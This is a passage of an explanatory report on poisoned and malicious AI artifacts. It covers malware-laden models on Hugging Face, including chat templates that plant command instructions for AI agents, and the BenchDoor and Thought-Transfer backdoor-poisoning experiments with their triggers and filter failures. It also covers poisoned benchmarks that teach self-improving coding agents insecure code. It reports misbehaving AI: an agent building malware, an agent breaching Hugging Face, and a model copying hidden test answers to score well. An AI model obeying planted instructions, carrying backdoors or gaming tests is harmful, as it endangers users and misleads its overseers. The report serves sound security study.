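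A more basic problem is that the study has no comparison group. We don't know how often code on GitHub refers to similar models that have no warning, so we can't say whether 22.1% is high or low. We also don't know how many developers chose a model before the scanner flagged it. If warnings halved a model's use, we couldn't tell from these figures.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers may put performance or ease of use ahead of security, or may not know about the risks, and they recommend surveys to find out. Their data contain no benchmark scores, so they cannot show that anyone accepted a flagged model because of a gain. The data do show that an artifact can get into a program without the code checking its origin. If a developer tries a compromised model because of a benchmark gain, the loading code will seldom include a check that could reject it.

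### Companies that weigh benefits against origin

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says cost, customization and "near-frontier performance" are driving adoption. It also warns that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

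The investigation named Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that all three briefed the lawmakers on how they had integrated the models. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 daily exchanges with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. It also reports that DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and that the company estimated replacing one embedded model could take six months.

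Neither company had paid the Chinese developers or signed a commercial agreement with them, so spending figures would leave out almost all of this use. Download counts would understate it nearly as much, because Airbnb could serve all those customers from a single download.

These cases are good evidence that practical benefits can outweigh worries about a model's origin, or at least that companies believe they can manage the risk. Running a model in the United States greatly reduces the chance of sending customers' data to China, as the committees accept, but it does not protect against a backdoor already in the weights.

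These cases are weaker evidence for the influence of benchmark scores. "Near-frontier" means that the models were good enough, not necessarily that they had the highest scores, and the companies also wanted low costs and the freedom to customise. They might have rejected a stronger model that cost much more or that they could not modify. The chairmen were also making a case for American alternatives. The press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China in its title of trying to get US companies "addicted" to its models. The three companies selected for this investigation are not a representative sample of American businesses.

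Their choice also differed from the developer's choice about the email adapter. Alibaba is a large company with a reputation and a business to lose, and thousands of outsiders have built on its models. Airbnb knew who had published Qwen, even if it couldn't inspect everything that went into the training. The anonymous account behind the adapter could disappear without harming its owner.

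## Malicious and mislabelled models found on public hubs

Attackers gain nothing from a malicious model that nobody downloads, so their guesses about what will attract downloads are evidence about why people adopt models. In the cases researchers have documented, most attackers offered either a well-known name or a model without its usual restrictions, and some tampered with things people already used. None of the confirmed attacks among these cases relied on a real benchmark gain. Reflection 70B, the clearest case of claimed scores attracting wide attention, was a failed launch, not an attack.

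### Models offered as "uncensored"

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Düzgün, a security researcher, found five malicious models from two accounts. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. Both accounts advertised their models as uncensored.

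All five models used GGUF, a file format for running language models on one's own computer. Besides the weights, a GGUF file usually contains a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text given to the model. Both accounts used the template to add instructions that never appeared in the chat window.

The account Mir2k published two of the models. It had attached a Windows program to the end of each file, where the usual software for running these models ignores it, so the models worked normally. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency, but something had to start it. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates contained an instruction to begin every reply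 with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it.

The account timdedid published three identical copies of a small Qwen model. When a user's message contained a common phrase such as "What is", the copies' template inserted a fake instruction to download and run a script. The instruction was meant for AI agents, programs that let a language model carry out tasks on a computer. It could work only if the model followed it and the agent had permission to run commands.

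Düzgün found the models two to five days after their upload. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five by 28 November and that the download count had reached 2,807 that day. Some of the later downloads may have come from people investigating the files. On 29 November, Cornelißen found a copy of one timdedid model still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models.

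Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. The title of Düzgün's article counts every download as a victim, but the text treats the download count only as an upper limit on the number of victims. Loading one of these models did no harm by itself. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program without the command that starts it.

The word "uncensored" is a good lure because an unknown account looks normal among the publishers of such models. Companies train their models to refuse certain requests, and other people modify the weights to remove those refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" in July 2026. Cornelißen points out that these versions often don't come from the original maker, so a user must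 also trust whoever changed the model.

An uncensored model is also offered as a kind of improvement, because it answers requests that the original refuses. A user can confirm this in a minute, without a benchmark. A benchmark would not have exposed Mir2k's models in their first days online, because until 26 November the template was clean and the added program did not affect their answers.

Mir2k may have been preparing a second lure. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) notes that the account also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected companies to release. If one of those models had come out, Mir2k would already have had a page with its name.

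### Copies of well-known models

Four other attacks in 2026 imitated models from large companies.

| What the page seemed to offer | Month | Downloads | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Qwen2 model | March | 108 | 3 days |
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter | May | about 244,000, almost certainly inflated | probably under a day |
| Small Qwen2 test models, in 31 repositories | September and October | over 32,000 | up to eight weeks |
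| A tuned version of Llama 3.2 | November | not reported | same day |

The fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter got the most attention. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and kept its link to OpenAI's documentation. The main change was an instruction to run a file that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with 667 likes.

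HiddenLayer, an AI security company, thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. The attacker faked popularity, which developers in the interviews relied on, and copied a thorough model card.

The same attacker may have tried other lures first. HiddenLayer found nearly identical malicious code in six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April, almost two weeks earlier. One was named after a Qwen model with reasoning distilled from Claude Opus, a much stronger model. Of the lures in these attacks, this name comes closest to a promise of better performance, but HiddenLayer does not mention any benchmark scores.

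The counterfeit Qwen2 models targeted people who run AI models on servers with graphics cards. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, summarises an investigation by the security company Pluto Security. The attacker used seven accounts and relied on a setting that lets a model's Python code run when someone loads the model. The most popular repository had 28,412 downloads but contained no model. Its code installed a cryptocurrency miner disguised as a Linux system process.

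Pluto Security found the first group of repositories because the attacker accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The researchers also saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator noticed.

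Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. It also warns that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers. The two could differ greatly here, because automated software tests might have downloaded the fake test model and the attacker could have inflated the download count.

The fake tuned Llama model seems to have been the work of an AI agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings of JFrog, a software security company. On 24 November, a new account published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", whose files contained code for stealing passwords and keys instead of weights. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had made it and posted that machine's secrets, including the agent's list of tasks, to Hugging Face. JFrog concluded with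 high confidence that an agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

Five hours later the account returned under a different name with a fake Mistral model. Hugging Face showed no warning for it, but disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The word "tuned" in the first model's name suggests an unquantified improvement over Meta's original.

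The smallest case may have been a trial run. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that was labelled in its settings file as a Qwen2 model and should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights. The actual file was 10.2 kilobytes, and loading it gave an attacker remote control of the computer. The account was called LQCTestingSpace, and its owner had changed the repository 12 times in two days. Neither the account's name nor the model's name, lqc_model, would have attracted anyone looking for Qwen2.

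At least three of these four attacks used pages that contained no working model, so any performance test would have exposed them. But the test would have come too late, because the malicious code ran when someone loaded the model. Developers who compare several candidates on their own data have to load all of them, including the ones they reject.

### Reflection 70B: the scores that outsiders could not reproduce

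On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the small company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. He called it the world's top open-source model. Davison, in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*, quotes the claim that it "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested". The training was supposed to teach the model to spot and correct its own mistakes before answering.

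The weights were on Hugging Face by the next day, and outsiders began testing them. On 7 September, the testing company Artificial Analysis reported Reflection 70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud*, the model scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B, the model it was built from.

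Shumer said that something had gone wrong during the upload and that the published files mixed several models. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that Shumer then gave selected testers access to a privately hosted version. Artificial Analysis got better results from it but could not confirm which model it was. Replacement weights on Hugging Face then did worse than the private version. Shumer apologised on 10 September.

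In early October 2024, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data for Reflection 70B, published an explanation. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) gives the original scores and Chaudhary's new ones.

| Benchmark | Announced | Measured again |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% |
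| GPQA (advanced science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% |

Chaudhary said a bug in the testing code had inflated some results, including those for MATH and GSM8K, and that checks had found no significant overlap between the training data and the benchmarks. Chaudhary released the weights, data and code so others could repeat the work. Chaudhary also said the launch should have waited for more testing. Shumer acknowledged that the model had not reached the scores first reported.

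Some doubts remained because users had seen the hosted version give answers that seemed to refer to Anthropic's Claude. Chaudhary could reproduce some of this behaviour but denied that the service had used Claude. Critics also asked why it had taken a month to release working weights. Still, a faulty upload and a bug in the testing code can produce large errors without any intent to deceive, and none of the complaints concerned a backdoor or malware.

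Reflection 70B is the best evidence among these cases that a claimed benchmark gain can get an artifact adopted quickly. Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of the cloud company Hyperbolic Labs, worked late to host the model and later became one of its critics. Shumer's announcement also offered a new training method and the story of a small company beating large ones, but the scores made that story worth repeating. The coverage gives no download count, so we can't say how many people used the model.

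The case also shows that a benchmark claim can attract scrutiny an attacker doesn't want. A claim to have the best open model in the world brought expert testers within two days. The five-point gain on sorting support emails would attract only the developer who wants it. Modest claims about narrow tasks are safer for an attacker, though each will reach fewer people.

### Changes to things people already trust

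Mir2k made its models dangerous after people had begun downloading them. Anyone who inspected the first version and later downloaded the newest one would have received an unchecked template. Software developers have dealt with this problem for longer, and two attacks in 2024 exploited trust in existing projects in different ways.

Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to xz Utils, a compression tool in most Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a hidden backdoor that could have let the attacker into computers running them. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks after the first release while investigating why remote logins had become roughly half a second slower. Most widely used Linux systems had not yet adopted the new versions.

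In the second attack, in December 2024, attackers tampered with the automated process that builds Ultralytics, a popular Python package for analysing images, so that official releases installed a cryptocurrency miner. The attackers did not need to spend time earning users' trust, because the developers' earlier work had already earned it. The maintainers removed the first bad release within a day.

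Of all these cases, xz Utils is the most like a compromised artifact with a real benchmark gain. Jia Tan's earlier contributions were visibly useful, and this led to Jia Tan getting the authority to publish releases. A stranger could build a reputation on the hub in a similar way, by publishing several harmless adapters that raise scores, and then publish one with a backdoor. Good results from the earlier adapters would be real evidence of the publisher's skill, but weak evidence about their intentions.

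The comparison also suggests why such an attack might be rare. Jia Tan's effort took years and could have given access to a vast number of computers. Most attackers on Hugging Face wanted passwords or free computing power, and copying a model card or renaming a file took them very little time, so they had no reason to train a better model.

Users already trust the hub itself. Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its internal systems, although Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company had seen no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. An attacker with such access might be able to alter an artifact without needing a lure.

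Attackers can also benefit from the hub's reputation without publishing a model. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package from April 2026 whose operator kept malware on Hugging Face and stored stolen data in private datasets there. To a company's security team, this traffic could look like ordinary use of the hub.

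### Why the known cases are easy ones

Incident reports include only the attacks that somebody noticed. Discovery often depended on a mistake by the attacker, such as the forgotten backup files or the agent that published its own secrets. The hub's scanners did not flag the counterfeit Qwen2 models, the 10-kilobyte file or the fake Mistral model. The short times before discovery are therefore less reassuring than they seem, because an attack that stays hidden for years isn't recorded until someone finds it.

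Malware in a file also leaves more evidence than a backdoor in the weights. The file has to contain a program, which usually contacts another computer or uses a suspicious amount of processing power, while a backdoored email adapter would do neither.

Düzgün's scan has the same limit despite its size. It examined chat templates and the unused space in model files but did not test how models respond to possible triggers. Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories is about 1.5 per million, but we can't use that rate to estimate how many models have backdoors in their weights.

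Counts of suspicious models can also be too high. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that JFrog once flagged around 100 worrying models on Hugging Face, and that other security researchers may have uploaded some of them. Many people who publish these reports also make security tools, which gives them a reason to present large numbers, and download counts are the easiest large numbers to find.

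We also know less about the lures than the cases suggest, because investigators recorded what each page offered but did not ask people why they downloaded the models. Someone who chose one of Mir2k's models may have wanted an uncensored model, or may have wanted that Qwen model in GGUF format and taken the first copy in the search results.

None of the malicious uploads was an adapter or a training dataset, and none is known to have had a backdoor in its weights. This is some evidence that criminals currently prefer easier methods. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has published an adapter with a real benchmark gain and a hidden backdoor, because such an adapter would work as advertised and users would have little reason to report it.

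## Experiments with poisoned data that raises benchmark scores

Researchers have built poisoned data that raises benchmark scores, though no confirmed attack on a public hub has used a real benchmark gain to attract users. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues released BenchDoor, a family of data-poisoning attacks that must both plant a backdoor and raise the model's score on a benchmark.

The BadNets attack only had to preserve accuracy, because its victim had already asked the attacker to train a model. An attacker who uploads a dataset to a hub still has to attract users, so Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the benchmark gain is above zero, however small, and the attack success rate (ASR) is high. They don't specify a threshold for a high ASR.

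Alongside the benchmark gain, they define a similar difference for the backdoor:

change in attack success = ASR(model after training, T) − ASR(base model, T)

T is a set of triggered inputs that the developer never sees. If the base model already gives the attacker's answer on 30% of these inputs, the poisoned data accounts for only 60 percentage points of a 90% ASR after training. The main results include the ASR after training but not before it, so readers can't calculate the increase.

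### Who controls which data

The five BenchDoor scenarios differ in what the attacker controls and what the developer trains on.

| Scenario | Attacker controls | Developer trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Training data | The poisoned training data |
| Direct reuse | Test set | The test questions |
| Rewritten reuse | Test set | A language model's rewrites of the test questions |
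| Filtered reuse | Test set | Only the rewrites that differ enough from the originals |
| Joint control | Training data and test set | The poisoned training data |

In the first scenario, the developer trains on the attacker's data and then tests the model on a benchmark that the attacker has not touched, such as the 500 labelled emails or any other private test set. The gain is a real improvement on that test.

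The other four scenarios involve what Wu and colleagues call an adversarial benchmark, which someone has built or altered to serve an attack. In the three reuse scenarios, some test questions contain the trigger, and the answer key gives the attacker's answer to them. A developer who uses the benchmark only for testing gets a slightly wrong score and no backdoor. The model acquires the backdoor when the developer trains it on the test questions. This breaks the rules of benchmarking, but developers sometimes do it by accident or to climb a ranking.

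A more careful developer might have a language model rewrite the questions before training on them and discard any rewrite that is too similar to an original. Wu and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how much wording two texts share in the same order.

An attacker who controls both the training and test sets can fool even a developer who keeps them strictly apart, by putting the same clue in both. In the multiple-choice version, the wording of the instruction varied with the position of the correct answer, so a model could learn to answer from the wording without knowing anything about the subject. The test set contained no backdoored examples, but a model could score higher on it by using the shortcut learned from the training data.

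### Gains in all 30 configurations

Wu and colleagues tried each scenario on three tasks with two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B. They trained the models with LoRA, and each combination took about two hours.

MMLU is a test of general knowledge with four options per question. The trigger was a pair of brackets around each option letter, and the attacker wanted the model to choose whichever option came first. Poisoned examples made up 5% of the data. TweetEval asks the model to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The trigger was a tweet about artificial intelligence, which the attacker wanted the model to label "negative". Poisoned examples made up 10% of the data.

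The third task, FalseReject, measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model gets credit for every such request it doesn't refuse outright. The attacker used harmless requests about preventing self-harm or reducing the harm of drug use as triggers, and wanted the model to refuse them. The poisoning rate was 2%.

Benchmark scores rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, and the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 82.33% to 100%. The scenario with an untouched test set is the most informative, because the attacker had no influence over the scoring.

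| Task | Model | Score before | Score after | Gain | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Qwen | 61.32 | 63.60 | 2.28 | 95.80% |
| MMLU | Gemma | 55.48 | 59.08 | 3.60 | 100% |
| TweetEval | Qwen | 56.48 | 73.84 | 17.36 | 99.67% |
| TweetEval | Gemma | 52.04 | 72.60 | 20.56 | 100% |
| FalseReject | Qwen | 53.04 | 90.30 | 37.26 | 91.67% |
| FalseReject | Gemma | 50.17 | 86.59 | 36.42 | 99.67% |

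In the first row, Qwen was trained on 20,000 questions, 1,000 of them poisoned. On 5,000 ordinary test questions, its correct answers rose from 3,066 to 3,180. The attack test used another 500 questions, all with bracketed option letters and a wrong first option. Qwen chose the first option 479 times.

A developer who tested this model in the ordinary format would see a small improvement and nothing odd. But the attacker chose a trigger that an adopter could easily find by accident. Many people put brackets around option letters, and anyone who reran the benchmark that way would see the score collapse.

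The 2.28-point gain is also small enough to treat with some caution. The choice of 5,000 questions gives each score a standard error of about 0.7 points, which probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Differences between training runs might explain more of it, but Wu and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The gains of 17 points or more on the other two tasks are much too large for this to be a concern, and a high ASR in 30 separate configurations is unlikely to be due to chance.

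MMLU's official training data may explain why the gain on that benchmark was so small. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that this data focuses on reading comprehension, whereas the test covers general knowledge in many subjects. According to *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023), the training questions come from several other question-answering benchmarks. Even without poison, such data might teach a model little of what MMLU tests.

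The missing base rates matter most for FalseReject. Before training on that task's examples, Qwen refused about 47% of the benchmark's harmless requests, so it may already have refused many of the triggered ones. Still, after training on the poisoned data, it refused 91.67% of requests on the attacker's two topics, self-harm and overdoses, and only about 10% of those on other topics.

### When the test set is part of the attack

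Scores rose much further on MMLU and TweetEval when the attacker controlled the test set. Qwen reached 98.98% on MMLU after training directly on the test questions, 93.90% after training on rewrites of them, and 93.36% after a similarity filter had removed the closest rewrites. The attack success rate was 99.40% with both the full and the filtered sets of rewrites.

Most of this gain came from ordinary contamination, since the model had seen the questions or similar ones. The backdoor raised scores slightly further on MMLU and TweetEval, because the corrupted answer key counted the attacker's answers as correct. On FalseReject, the backdoor reduced the gain, because refusing a harmless request lowers the score. Gains there were about 17 to 22 points in the reuse scenarios, compared with 36 or 37 on the untouched test.

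Rewriting does remove some triggers. Wu and colleagues compared four kinds on MMLU by having three language models paraphrase the questions. Rare words inserted as triggers disappeared completely, and invisible characters survived in at most 0.8% of examples. The bracketed letters and the topic of AI survived almost every time, because the letters are part of the answer format and the topic is part of the meaning. Rewriting a dataset therefore gives some protection against triggers that are out-of-place words or characters, but very little against a subject or a style.

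Joint control raised Qwen's score to 99.18% on MMLU and 99.96% on TweetEval. Scores this high ought to worry an adopter. People often disagree about whether a tweet is neutral or mildly negative, and the same model reached only 73.84% when its poisoned training data lacked the shared clue. A gain of a few points on an independent test is much easier to believe than a near-perfect score.

The amount of poisoned data the attack needed varied widely. When the TweetEval training data was poisoned, 100 examples out of 10,000 (1%) were enough for an ASR of at least 99%. In the three reuse scenarios on the same task, a 2% poisoning rate produced an ASR below 8%. The difference had disappeared by a rate of 10%. Wu and colleagues suggest that repeating or paraphrasing a small test set gives the model too narrow a range of examples to learn the trigger properly.

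### A weaker result with preference data

The attack was much less effective with preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers to the same request. Wu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the pairs so that the preferred answer took a negative view of AI. They used two different models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and measured helpfulness on a benchmark that the attacker had not altered.

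Pythia gained 1 point on the benchmark, and its attack success rate rose from 1% to 30%. Qwen gained 18.3 points, but its attack success rate reached only 7%.

After training, both models gave a higher probability to the attacker's preferred answer in more than 98% of the poisoned pairs, but they seldom wrote such answers themselves when they got new prompts. This training works on how a model ranks given answers, which is a different skill from producing them. The result shows that a poisoned dataset can deliver a large gain while its backdoor mostly fails. It doesn't show that preference data is safe, because it covers only one backdoor and one form of preference optimisation.

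### Whether the poison helps the score

For MMLU and TweetEval, the baseline was the original model with no extra training. Any decent training data for the task might have raised its score. The table therefore shows that a model trained on poisoned data can outscore one with no extra training, which is much easier than outscoring one trained on a clean dataset of the same kind.

In an appendix to the BenchDoor paper, Wu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for Qwen. On all three tasks, the gain on the untouched benchmark shrank as the rate rose. The clean examples were raising the score and the poisoned ones were reducing that gain, so a clean version of the same dataset would very likely have raised the score more.

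The baseline for FalseReject was fairer because it was a model trained on the same number of examples, but these were all general instruction-following examples, with none from FalseReject's own training data. The benchmark's original paper, *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), gives an idea of what clean data achieves. Its five models were trained on the same mixture of 12,000 general and 1,300 FalseReject examples. All five scored between 95.62% and 99.24%, while the BenchDoor models scored 90.30% and 86.59%.

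The comparison is only indirect, because Zhang and colleagues used different models, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the BenchDoor test left out requests on the attacker's two topics. Still, a shortfall would not be surprising. The 266 poisoned examples were only 2% of the 13,300 training examples, but they were all among the 1,300 meant to correct needless refusals, so about a fifth of those taught the model to refuse.

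The gains are therefore weaker evidence that developers would adopt poisoned data. A developer with no other data for a task might well take a poisoned dataset that adds 17 points, but one who compares it with a clean dataset could find that the clean one adds more, perhaps by several points. The attack works best where clean data is scarce or developers don't compare datasets.

An attacker can avoid this drawback by leaving the answers unchanged. In *Thought-Transfer* (January 2026), Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues also required their poisoned data to raise scores. They used a set of 1,000 hard problems with worked solutions, which developers use to teach a model to reason step by step. They changed the working in ten of the chemistry solutions to mention a nonexistent textbook, but kept the questions and final answers the same.

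A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on this set recommended the fictional book in 79% of its answers about resources for learning organic chemistry. It never did so on other topics. That figure is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of about two points, so the effect is repeatable. In another version, altered chemistry solutions led the model to recommend a particular VPN service in 69% of its answers about online privacy, a subject that did not otherwise appear in the altered problems. That model's scores rose as well:

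| Benchmark | Base model | After poisoned training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 78.0% | 88.2% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 39.4% | 51.0% |
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 20.0% | 33.3% |

AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the last row amounts to four more correct answers. The other two are firmer evidence.

Chaudhari and colleagues also varied the share of altered solutions. The attack success rate rose from 0% with no altered solutions to over 80% when 2% were altered, while the benchmark scores barely changed. The clean data therefore gave about the same gain as the poisoned data.

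The model's factual claims were harder to change than its recommendations. When the altered working taught a false idea about chemistry, the attack success rate was 43%, and a false idea about the privacy of VPNs appeared in only 22% of answers. The model's earlier training data had presumably included the correct version many times. Smaller models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, scored lower after training on the dataset, so a developer using one would have had good reason to discard the trained model.

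An attacker who copies a good dataset and alters ten solutions can therefore match the original's gain but not exceed it, so scores alone give a developer no reason to choose the copy over the original. The attacker would still need a convincing page, an inflated download count or a dataset that nobody else has, much like the people who uploaded fake copies of well-known models.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they used the benchmark gain only as a stand-in for the incentive to adopt, and that reputation, cost and company policy also affect the choice. Neither experiment tested whether real developers would take a poisoned dataset.

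### Why two standard filters failed

A developer might try to remove poisoned examples before training. Wu and colleagues tested two common filters that score every example by how suspicious it looks.

One filter uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, on the assumption that poisoned text reads oddly. In BenchDoor, the poisoned text was less surprising than the clean text. On TweetEval, for example, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned inputs and 233 for clean ones. When set to discard no more than 5% of clean examples, the filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned MMLU questions and none of the poisoned examples in the other two tasks.

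The other filter looks for examples whose answers the model finds hard to predict after some training, on the theory that wrong answers are hard to learn. But the poisoned answers all followed one simple rule. After two passes through the data, the model predicted them more easily than the clean ones.

Both filters were measured by AUROC, the probability that a filter rates a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The second filter scored 0.029 on MMLU and 0.000 on the other two tasks, so it almost always rated the clean example as more suspicious. Reversing its ranking would have separated the two groups almost perfectly.

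Wu and colleagues mention that filtering in the opposite direction may help, but they did not develop the idea. I expect it to work less well outside this experiment.

The developer would have to know in advance whether to remove low-perplexity or high-perplexity examples, and honest data also contains many easy, predictable examples. A language model wrote the poisoned tweets about AI, so some of the perplexity signal may reflect the difference between smooth machine-written text and real tweets rather than the poisoning.

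The altered solutions in *Thought-Transfer* were harder to detect. A perplexity filter that caught 15% of them also discarded 18% of the clean ones, which is worse than picking at random. Chaudhari and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how consistent each solution was. When they blended the advertisement smoothly into the working, this method caught 18% of the altered solutions and discarded 14% of the clean ones. It caught 41% of the altered solutions when they simply added the advertisement at the end.

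### A benchmark that rewards insecure code

In the BenchDoor and *Thought-Transfer* experiments, the benchmark gain is separate from the harm and serves as bait. The harmful behavior can also be what raises the score. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) built a benchmark on which a program could improve its score only by learning to write insecure code. Kohno also co-authored BenchDoor.

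They tested coding agents that modify themselves. Such an agent uses a language model to write programs. After taking a benchmark, it analyzes its failures and rewrites its instructions or tools to improve its next score, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The title refers to a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson about a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Thompson's compiler reinserted its own backdoor whenever someone rebuilt it from clean code.

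The main benchmark had five tasks that involved fetching a page over HTTPS, the secure web protocol. A program normally checks the website's certificate to confirm it has reached the right site. The test servers all used certificates that fail this check, so only a program that skipped it could pass. Skipping the check is sometimes reasonable on a company's internal network, but on the public web it lets an attacker intercept the connection.

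Roesner and Kohno then ran the improved agents three times on each of ten ordinary tasks, none of which called for skipping the check. Where the table lists two numbers, they come from separate runs.

| Agent | Language model | Score on poisoned benchmark | Insecure solutions to ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | Qwen3.5-397B | 100%, 100% | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 |
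| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | gpt-oss-120b | 40%, 60% | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20%, 40% | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Qwen3.5-397B | 100%, 100% | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 30 of 30 |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100%, 100% | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 |

Only the agents with perfect scores wrote insecure code, and they all did so every time. Anyone who picked the agent with the best score would have picked a compromised one. Agents that improved themselves on a clean version of the benchmark, with valid certificates, wrote no insecure solutions.

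In its original form, the Darwin Gödel Machine resisted the attack. Its instructions were to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials it never built a tool that would write the insecure code. Roesner and Kohno removed that guidance and encouraged it to build tools that produce reusable code. An attacker who supplies only a benchmark couldn't make this change, so the first row of the table shows a weakness of the altered system. The machine's developers had included the guidance to prevent overfitting to benchmarks, and it happened to protect against poisoning too.

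The other two agents needed no such change. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a committee of three language-model reviewers examines each proposed modification, but the committee let the insecure instructions through. In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent itself called the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a fix. The reviewers only asked it to simplify the wording, and the insecure instruction stayed.

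In early trials for Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the hidden tests and model answers, which were still in the project's version history, and copied from them. Roesner and Kohno fixed this before the main experiment.

### Where the poisoned benchmark failed

Other flaws were harder to teach. One benchmark required the agent to add a hidden command that returned every record in a database. The modified Darwin Gödel Machine learned to do this in one of two runs with Qwen, adding the command in 12 of 30 ordinary tasks. The other two agents didn't learn it. Skipping a certificate check is common in the code that models are trained on, while the hidden command was an arbitrary rule that the agents tended to treat as specific to those tasks.

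Two other benchmarks partly succeeded. One rewarded programs that accepted digitally signed data without checking the signature, and the three agents then skipped the check in 43, 15 and 35 of 48 ordinary tasks. The other rewarded an unsafe way of loading configuration files. The modified Darwin Gödel Machine adopted it completely, while the other two agents often used a method that was less dangerous but still weaker than the standard one.

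Every task in these benchmarks taught the flaw. An attacker would probably have to hide a few such tasks among hundreds of normal ones to avoid notice, and Roesner and Kohno leave open whether so few would be enough to teach the flaw. The three agents are research systems, and the authors knew of no one using them to write production code.

### How long the contamination lasted

Roesner and Kohno let one contaminated agent of each kind keep improving itself with a different benchmark. The table shows how many of 30 ordinary tasks each agent still solved insecurely afterwards.

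| New benchmark | Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks with valid certificates | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security test with a certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks designed to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

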